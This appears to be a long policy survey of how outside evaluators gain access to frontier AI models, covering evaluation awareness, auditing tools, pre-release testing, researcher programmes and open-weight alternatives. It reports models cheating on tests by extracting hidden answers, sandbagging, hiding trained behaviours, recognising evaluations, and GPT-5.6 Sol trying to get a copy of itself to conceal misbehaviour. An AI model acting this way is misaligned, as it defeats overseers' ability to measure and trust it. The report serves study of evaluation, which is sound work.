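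Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. For instance, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can spoil a test of ability as well as a test of behaviour. The BrowseComp benchmark tests whether models can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

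To measure how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to alter that awareness and rerun the test. Apollo Research and Anthropic have both done this, using methods that ordinary black-box access does not allow. Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When it removed thoughts about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when it inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour.

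An outsider can still try the cruder method of telling the model that it is in a test. Two days after Fable 5.2's release, peralice (2026) tried this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line about a benchmark that measures behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. An outsider can easily make a model more suspicious, but convincing a suspicious model that a test scenario is real is much harder without access to its internals.

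The OpenAI paper *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose made a large one. Stating the correct purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from stating an incorrect one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

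This weakens the simple account in which a model detects a test and behaves better during it. But it doesn't restore confidence in black-box results, since a score that is too low is also misleading, and an evaluator may not know whether a score is too low or too high. Hsu and Arnesen needed records of the models' decisions in production to measure the gap, and outsiders rarely have these records. Access to them may therefore be as valuable here as access to the model's internals.

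Apollo Research concluded in May 2026 that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects any black-box result, though the OpenAI results suggest that "always" is too strong. Apollo asked for access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards and the model's internal activity. If a company can suppress test awareness in its own evaluations, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. It also thinks outsiders should get whatever access the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo tests models for a living, so it would benefit from this access. But the request for equal access is easier to defend than the assumption about awareness, because it covers only what the company itself found necessary.

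### Access without the skill to use it

More access does not help evaluators who can't use it well. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and each trained not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

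With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were all black-box and used a helper model to write many varied prompts. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs with the tool that made the target continue raw text, 53.2% with the one that made it write the user's next message, and 51.6% with the one that made it finish an answer whose opening words the tool had supplied. White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on the models most strongly trained not to confess.

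Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the agent, which they call a "tool-to-agent gap". Agents sometimes ignored a tool or followed its false leads. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. An interpretability tool correctly pointed to competitive programming, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this.

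AuditBench is good evidence against ranking methods by depth of access alone, but it doesn't contradict the sandbagging game. Its hidden behaviours could appear in the model's text if the agent found the right prompt, whereas Cedar's answers looked just like those of an honest weak model. AuditBench also didn't test fine-tuning, the method that worked best on Cedar. Its most effective tools count as black-box, but they need more control over the input than a chat window offers, so the developer has to permit them. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might also make better use of the white-box tools.

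Black-box methods can be enough when a model isn't hiding anything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) describes a test of five models, three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to conceal it, and two harmless. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts per model. A human auditor with two hours to study the results classified all five models correctly, but the agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of notes. The human auditor does similar work on Anthropic's real models, and few outside teams have that experience.

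How much evaluators can do with access depends on how much time they have. The auditors in the sandbagging game had the right method for Oak but did not get round to using it. Charnock and colleagues argue that information is less useful in a short evaluation because evaluators do not have time to read it. A week of white-box access may therefore help an evaluator less than a month of fine-tuning access.

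The tools are also still unreliable. The auditors' probes were correct about Cedar, but double negatives could set them off, so the auditors were right to be cautious. After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recognisable features. On an ordinary model taking the same tests, the most active feature concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. An auditor could easily have mistaken that for sandbagging. In AuditBench, sparse autoencoders gave the agent little help on any type of model, and a tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty cut the agent's success from 35.5% to 22.3%. Models steered this way often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. Evaluators therefore have good reason to check these tools' results against the model's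 behaviour.

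## Testing by outsiders before a model is released

Outsiders usually first see a frontier model when its developer invites them to test it. The developer chooses testers mostly by field of risk. In 2025, OpenAI had Pattern Labs test its o3 model's hacking skills and Apollo Research look for scheming, according to OpenAI's response to a survey of AI companies' safety practices by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive a checkpoint, usually through an API, and sometimes also a version with reduced safeguards. They run their own tests for a few days or weeks and write up what they found. The company reviews the draft and normally puts a summary in the system card.

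### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version with reduced safeguards, and let it read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, for outside testers, and updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*.

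METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model can complete half the time. But on METR's software tasks, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests its work had to pass. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts in which Sol cheated.

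| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. As with Claude Mythos 5.1, METR's main conclusion depended partly on evidence from the model's developer.

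METR focused more on what the model could do than on what it tended to do, because it thinks limited ability is still the more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control. It did learn of some bad tendencies, partly from incidents that OpenAI disclosed, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR might worry more about a future model with fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a test just before release can't rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

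The reassurance looked weaker after July, when agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in at Hugging Face during a test in which OpenAI was not monitoring their reasoning. METR had praised OpenAI's monitoring of internal deployments, but that monitoring did not cover these test runs.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it did not change any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

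### How the practice grew

OpenAI invited outside specialists to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. These red teamers typically spend around ten hours each with a model and improvise, while specialist evaluation teams use tests that may have taken them thousands of hours to build. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release that year, but it seems to have had no special access to new models for about a year afterwards. In early 2024, Google let outside groups use a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks and turn its safety filters down or off.

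In December 2024, the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1. They had tested the model during what NIST, the US standards agency, calls "a limited period of pre-deployment access", and they gave OpenAI their findings before it released the model.

The time outside evaluators had with o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, became a point of contention. In a survey, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had was more than two weeks. The next option was more than three weeks, so the true figure was presumably between two and three. During that time the evaluators received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates, and results from an early checkpoint may not hold for the released version.

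OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes three kinds of external testing. In independent evaluations, outsiders apply their own methods. The other two kinds are more limited. In a methodology review, outsiders check the company's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI had outsiders review its test of how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if a malicious user trained it further. OpenAI argued that few outsiders had the computing infrastructure and expertise to repeat that experiment. In expert probing, specialists try the model on problems from their own field. For example, a panel of biology experts worked through scenarios of their own with a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help a novice.

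OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts with testers, which treat a non-public model, its outputs and testers' work with it as confidential. An evaluator who found something alarming would therefore need OpenAI's written permission to warn the public before release.

| Model | Outside testers | Time | Access | Publication of pre-release findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs | More than two weeks at most | Early checkpoints and launch candidates; filters off or a helpful-only version for some | OpenAI must approve |
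| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR and others | At least four weeks for METR | Early checkpoints; fewer safeguards or raw chain of thought for some | OpenAI must approve |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not known | Final checkpoint, reduced-safeguard version, raw chain of thought | OpenAI's communications and legal teams must approve |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | Ten business days | API with the model's reasoning visible | Not known |

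Access to a model's reasoning has become more common, but the few known dates don't show testers getting steadily more time.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) covers how to set up and report a test. A result can depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. It can also depend on the budget, meaning how many tokens the model may use. In one of UK AISI's hacking tests, performance improved by up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and it was still improving at 100 million. OpenAI wants evaluators to present such a score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

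OpenAI asks evaluators who measure its models' abilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, because a bare interface may make a model look weaker than it is for ordinary users. It also advises them on how to get the best performance out of a model. This helps testers with little time, though it gives the company some influence over how outsiders test its own product.

Under the playbook, reports should also explain how evaluators checked for distortions, including refusals, leaked answers and cheating. When METR corrected for cheating by GPT-5.4, its estimate of the model's time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6. The equivalent correction for GPT-5.6 Sol cut the estimate from more than 270 hours to about 11.

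Reports that followed this advice would be much easier to interpret. But OpenAI's list of details to publish omits how many days the evaluator had and whether the company approved the text. METR volunteered the latter in its post about Sol. OpenAI also left open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour, as opposed to ability or the strength of safeguards.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

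In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. The models were already on sale, so this wasn't pre-release testing, but the testers had the experience of a leading developer. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API. According to OpenAI (2025), both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. The models kept any refusals they had learned in training.

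OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's. In one test the developer's instructions contained a secret password, and both Claude models matched o3's perfect score at protecting it. The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. On questions that test whether models make things up, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made things up more often. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall rates of scheming in the tests for it.

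Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic's tests found no seriously misaligned model. o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

These results are a poor basis for ranking the two companies. In one test, OpenAI took prompts that its red teamers had found by attacking particular models and replayed them to the others. Many of these prompts targeted weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, so it was no surprise that Claude did well. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude performed about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

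The exercise was more useful as a source of new tests. Anthropic said, in a passage quoted by VentureBeat, that no single team could think of every worthwhile scenario. OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior" because they covered areas outside its usual priorities. But each company chose which tests to run and published its own findings, and neither had any authority over the other's releases.

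### Government testers

The British and American institutes also depend on developers' cooperation. UK AISI begins with automated tests, including question sets and tasks for agents, such as finding text hidden in a target computer system. If the results are worrying or surprising, its specialists probe the model by hand. It may also run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as web search. To avoid inflating scores, it keeps the tasks it uses for elicitation separate from the test tasks.

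Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

That arrangement proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by then declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that draws on Politico, names Mythos 5.1 as a model to which Anthropic limited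 the institute's access.

The Trump administration soon dropped its request, according to a Telegraph story of 11 October relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said the institute would keep its pre-release access. A request from a foreign government was enough to cause the short interruption.

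The US institute made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers often give it models with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow it to test in classified settings.

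A second American route began with the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order rules out a compulsory licence for releasing a model. The NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. This is the main objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which recommends making federally funded research centres the assessors because they don't depend on developers for money.

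Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others agreed to the resulting framework in August, but that the government did not plan to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it was still secret on 10 September. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing sources, says the framework covers only closed models and requires secure storage of the models and detailed records of who uses them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. Testing these versions makes the results more relevant to what customers will use, but does not address harm during training or early internal use.

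The US institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has become less open. It has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference with the findings, while others think the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money.

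The British AI Security Institute still publishes research. In one comparison, it found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Such studies are useful to the public, but they can't replace a report on a particular model when it is released.

In December 2026 the White House announced a further set of voluntary promises. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

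### Whether companies use and report the results

Critics complain that companies hardly use outside testers, or report only the findings that suit them. The first complaint was fair for some companies in 2025. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no independent test of its model's dangerous capabilities before release, though it has since agreed to testing by the US government. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI said it had commissioned outside testing, but then explained that it "intend[ed]" to share its model with organisations it preferred not to name. OpenAI, by contrast, named five outside testers of o3 and described what each had examined.

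Selective reporting is harder to judge because readers can't see what a company leaves out. OpenAI said in the same survey that it makes the final decision on what its system cards contain. It also said that evaluators need its permission to discuss testing done before release, but not to publish tests they run afterward. OpenAI can therefore omit an unfavorable result, though this doesn't show that it has.

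Companies have also published unflattering results from outside testers. In the playbook, OpenAI reports that UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack method that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. The playbook also describes a test by Apollo Research in which high scores might have led to the model being retrained or held back. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test. Anthropic published METR's independent review alongside its own risk assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

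There is less evidence that outside tests change what companies release. OpenAI says they have shaped its deployment decisions, but its clearest example is a change to how it tested a model. After reviewers of gpt-oss criticised its tests, OpenAI changed them and published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected others. This is good practice, but a release delayed or cancelled because of an outside finding would be stronger evidence, and OpenAI describes none in its November account or its playbook.

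OpenAI says it reviews testers' reports to protect confidential information and correct factual errors, and that it shows evaluators its own summaries before publishing them. METR agrees that a company may reasonably check for sensitive technical details. But none of this helps readers find out whether a company left out an unfavourable test. Companies could make that easier to check by listing in each system card every outside test they commissioned, including those whose results they could not publish.

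## Researchers who work through public products and access programmes

Most researchers have no contract with a developer. They open an account, pay for tokens and can start on the day a model goes on sale. peralice's test of how a hint about benchmarks changed Fable 5.2's cheating needed only this kind of access. With an ordinary API, a researcher can write the system prompt, give the model tools, run it as an agent and repeat a test thousands of times. The researcher also chooses the question, and OpenAI has said that nobody needs its permission to publish tests they run after a release. This freedom is the main advantage of working without a contract, but the researcher can study only what the company sells.

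### What limits an ordinary account

Price limits the size of a study. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, and Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. At Fable 5.2's list prices, a single attempt using the 100 million tokens that UK AISI allowed in one hacking test would cost at least $800 before any discount for repeated text. Studying rare behaviour costs much more. Ruling out failure rates above one in ten million would take 30 million trials without a failure, and at 500 tokens per reply, the output alone would cost $600,000.

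Users also can't read the model's full reasoning. They can ask for a summary, but Fable models refuse prompts to include the reasoning itself in the answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists common causes of these refusals, including a scratchpad that the model fills in before it answers and a "reasoning" field in structured output. Researchers who study deception often use such scratchpads, so they may have to redesign an established test to run it on Fable.

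The classifiers that screen requests check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that text the user never typed can trigger a block. After a block in the apps, the conversation stays on a weaker Opus model until the user switches back.

A model's name can also stay the same while its behaviour changes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on 6 August 2026, which cut the number of blocks by about 85%. Fable 5's biology scores from June and September are therefore not comparable. Anthropic announced the classifier update, but Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that developers had complained earlier in the year that the company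 quietly altered its coding tool, Claude Code, and made it worse.

Some testers choose not to evaluate a model because of the terms of access. Everyone who used Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it did not want to expose its private questions.

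A researcher who tests safeguards also risks losing their account, because good-faith attempts to break a model look much like attempts to misuse it. In September 2024 OpenAI emailed warnings to users who had tried to make its o1 models reveal their reasoning. One of them, Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, complained that the warning hindered his safety testing (Edwards, *Ban warnings fly as users dare to probe the "thoughts" of OpenAI's latest model*, Ars Technica, 2024).

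### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Users can see all these limits, but when Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added one they could not see. At first, its safeguards against helping with frontier AI development weakened Fable's answers without telling the user, instead of refusing requests. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic listed three possible methods: rewriting the prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or using a small set of additional trained weights.

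This made some test results impossible to interpret, because evaluators couldn't tell which answers were affected, as they at least can with ordinary refusals. Suppose Fable solves 60% of a set of training-infrastructure tasks at full strength and 20% when weakened, and the safeguards act on half the tasks. The evaluator would see a score of 40%, the same as if the model solved 40% of the tasks with no interference. More trials would only measure the 40% more precisely.

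Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That concentration matters more to researchers than the small overall share. If those organisations sent average amounts of traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would have been affected. They may well be heavier users than average, which would lower the share, but AI researchers could still expect to meet the restriction far more often than other users.

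Researchers and policy experts objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and writes Interconnects, called the secrecy "appalling" and said he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Lambert has an interest in open models doing well, but AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also objected.

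The restriction was hard to limit to Anthropic's rivals. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic had named a narrower target than AI research in general, but argues that the line between frontier development and other research, including much safety research, is extremely blurry. For example, a safety researcher may need the same training code as a competitor.

Anthropic backed down the next day and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". Its explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, was that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to be robust to probing. An invisible one can be narrower, with few false alarms, so Anthropic could release the model sooner. This is a real engineering reason, but the safeguard depended on users not knowing when it was acting,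 which evaluators need to know.

Anthropic changed how it applied and disclosed the restriction, but did not remove it. It revised the system card on 11 June and recorded the change in its changelog. Fable now visibly handed flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it did with cybersecurity and biology requests, and API refusals came with a stated reason. Willison welcomed the notice but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 all still divert a narrow set of requests about frontier model development, now to Opus 5, and Anthropic's documentation acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can trigger a refusal. Customers, including researchers trying to map where the restriction begins, pay for these refusals even when the model has produced no output. Anthropic says this is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards.

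### Scoring a model that sometimes steps aside

When a block is visible, evaluators can tell that an answer is missing, but they still have to decide how to count it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how several evaluators handled this with Fable 5. Most of the blocks they encountered concerned science and security rather than AI development.

The testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one in which Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused and one in which refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two models together scored 93.18%, which ranked second. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, which ranked 94th. This lower score is a fair measure of what a user gets from Fable alone, but only a lower bound on Fable's knowledge. On the firm's overall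 index, the two methods gave nearly the same score (75.14% and 74.92%).

Evaluators can also leave out the blocked tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% where Opus took over. The tasks Opus took over may have been harder, so this difference doesn't measure how much the safeguards lowered performance. To find out, an evaluator would have to run those tasks on Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use.

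The switch was easy to miss because Claude Code recorded it in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. The API now names the model in each response, but later turns in a diverted conversation can go straight to the fallback model without the usual switch marker. An evaluator who counts only the markers would therefore attribute some of Opus's work to Fable. Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, records each refusal and its category, though Anthropic doesn't assign a category to every refusal.

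### What the researcher programmes add

Developers run programmes for outside researchers, but most only make the public product cheaper. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes grants of up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months on publicly available models. If OpenAI charged what Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2, the full amount would pay for one attempt with 100 million tokens. OpenAI particularly encourages applications from early-stage researchers with little money, who may not be able to run a small study without the grant.

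Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes a similar programme for AI safety and alignment research. In 2025 Anthropic said it could not offer participants any non-public or experimental models. It is more generous to scientists in other fields. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* (August 2026), the AI for Science programme offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, but biologists and chemists can use only Opus models for their professional work. Under the programme's rules, Anthropic chooses recipients at its sole discretion.

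In 2025, Google's documentation for the Gemini API also described credits and higher rate limits for academics, which Google could grant or withdraw at its discretion. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, gives researchers much more access by publishing a model's weights.

| Route | Who can use it | What it provides | More than the public product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers at academic or research institutions, and nonprofits | Up to $1,000 in credits, for work on AI's risks and effects on society | No |
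| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Researchers in AI safety and alignment | Free credits | No |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Researchers on scientific topics that Anthropic considers a priority | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | No |
| Google Gemini Academic Program | Academics in supported countries | Credits and higher rate limits | Only in volume |
| Moonshot's open weights | Anyone | The model itself | Yes |

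ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, OpenAI's largest programme by headcount, doesn't provide deeper access either. It will give 100,000 scientists free use of ChatGPT's advanced features, starting with 10,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). OpenAI's safety fellowship offers a stipend, computing power and mentors from its staff, but no access to its internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*.

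Two smaller OpenAI programmes do offer access that researchers can't buy. Through the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, selected institutions with service agreements get more detailed answers on dual-use biology, much as vetted users of Mythos do at Anthropic. Applicants to the *Economic Research Exchange* can request data on how people use ChatGPT, the API or Codex. Safety researchers could use such data too, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but the Exchange is for economics, and OpenAI has to approve the data.

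None of this protects a researcher who needs to send a model harmful requests. Anthropic does not exempt AI for Science participants from its Usage Policy, and its enforcement team acts when an organisation's prompts break the rules too often. Someone measuring how often Claude refuses harmful requests could easily send enough of them to trigger enforcement.

### Safe harbours and flaw reporting

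In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues proposed protecting safety researchers from lawsuits and the loss of their accounts. They argued that companies' terms and their enforcement discourage safety research because researchers fear both. They considered researcher programmes a poor substitute for independent access because these are underfunded and companies choose who takes part.

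Under the proposal's legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts. The company could let a trusted body such as a university vouch for researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. The legal promise places little burden on a company, but the technical one is harder to keep because an automated system that blocks attackers can't detect a user's motives. Outside vouching helps with this, but it favours researchers at established institutions.

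A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens after someone finds a flaw. Software security has long had standard ways of reporting bugs, but a person who finds a way round a chatbot's safeguards may not know whom to tell. The same attack may also work on several companies' models, so a report to one company leaves the others exposed. The paper recommended standard flaw reports, company disclosure programmes that cover more kinds of flaw and protect those who report them, and a central body to pass each report to everyone affected by the flaw.

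Anthropic has adopted part of this. It accepts reports of ordinary software bugs under its Responsible Disclosure Policy, and reports of safety flaws through the scheme described in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Researchers have to apply to join the safety scheme, and all participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. The scheme gives Anthropic useful warnings and testers an authorised way to attack the model, but it does much less for other developers whose models have the same flaw, or for researchers who want to publish. OpenAI's life science programme relaxes the model's refusals for a few institutions, but OpenAI still monitors them and enforces its usage policies. Both schemes protect people the company has already chosen, so they leave out the other researchers whom Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect.

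### Open-weight models as a substitute

Anyone with enough computing power can study an open-weight model's internal activity and retrain it without asking permission, which is most of what AL3 would provide on a closed model. The developer can't suspend the researcher's access or alter the downloaded copy, so someone else can repeat the experiment years later. However, the developer usually keeps the training data and its internal test results secret.

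The largest open models need more hardware than most university groups own. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American project led by Northeastern University, lets researchers run experiments on shared hardware. As *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains, a researcher writes a short program that specifies which internal activity to record or change, and sends it to a server that already has the model loaded. The server runs the experiment and returns the results. Many people can use the same copy of the model, so nobody has to pay for a machine that sits idle between experiments. But the service can host only models whose weights its operators can obtain, which excludes Claude and OpenAI's closed models.

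Open models also lag behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Three months hardly matters for questions about how language models work in general, because a researcher can study how probes fail, or whether fine-tuning reveals a hidden ability, on a model from last year.

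A three-month lag matters more when the behaviour being studied is new. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 only ten weeks apart, yet awareness of being tested affected the newer model's choices noticeably more often. The lag is also longer when counted from the date developers' staff can use a model. METR had Mythos 5.2 almost seven weeks before its release, so a comparable open model might arrive four or five months after the closed one was in use. For particular skills, the lag can be longer than the average. UK AISI found a lag of four to seven months in hacking.

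Waiting for an open model to catch up with Claude doesn't close the whole gap, because the two models have been trained differently. The open model may score as well as Claude but cheat, refuse or recognise tests in different ways. Results from an open model such as Kimi can suggest what to look for in Claude, but researchers still have to test Claude to find out whether it has the same flaw, and they can only do that through the public API unless Anthropic offers more access.

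## Evaluators who work inside the companies

Even a researcher who has a model's weights can't see how the developer trained it, what the developer's staff use it for, or whether anyone monitors it during that use. To judge those things, evaluators need access to the company's records and the people who keep them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to host embedded evaluators, but on quite different terms.

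### What a finished model can't show

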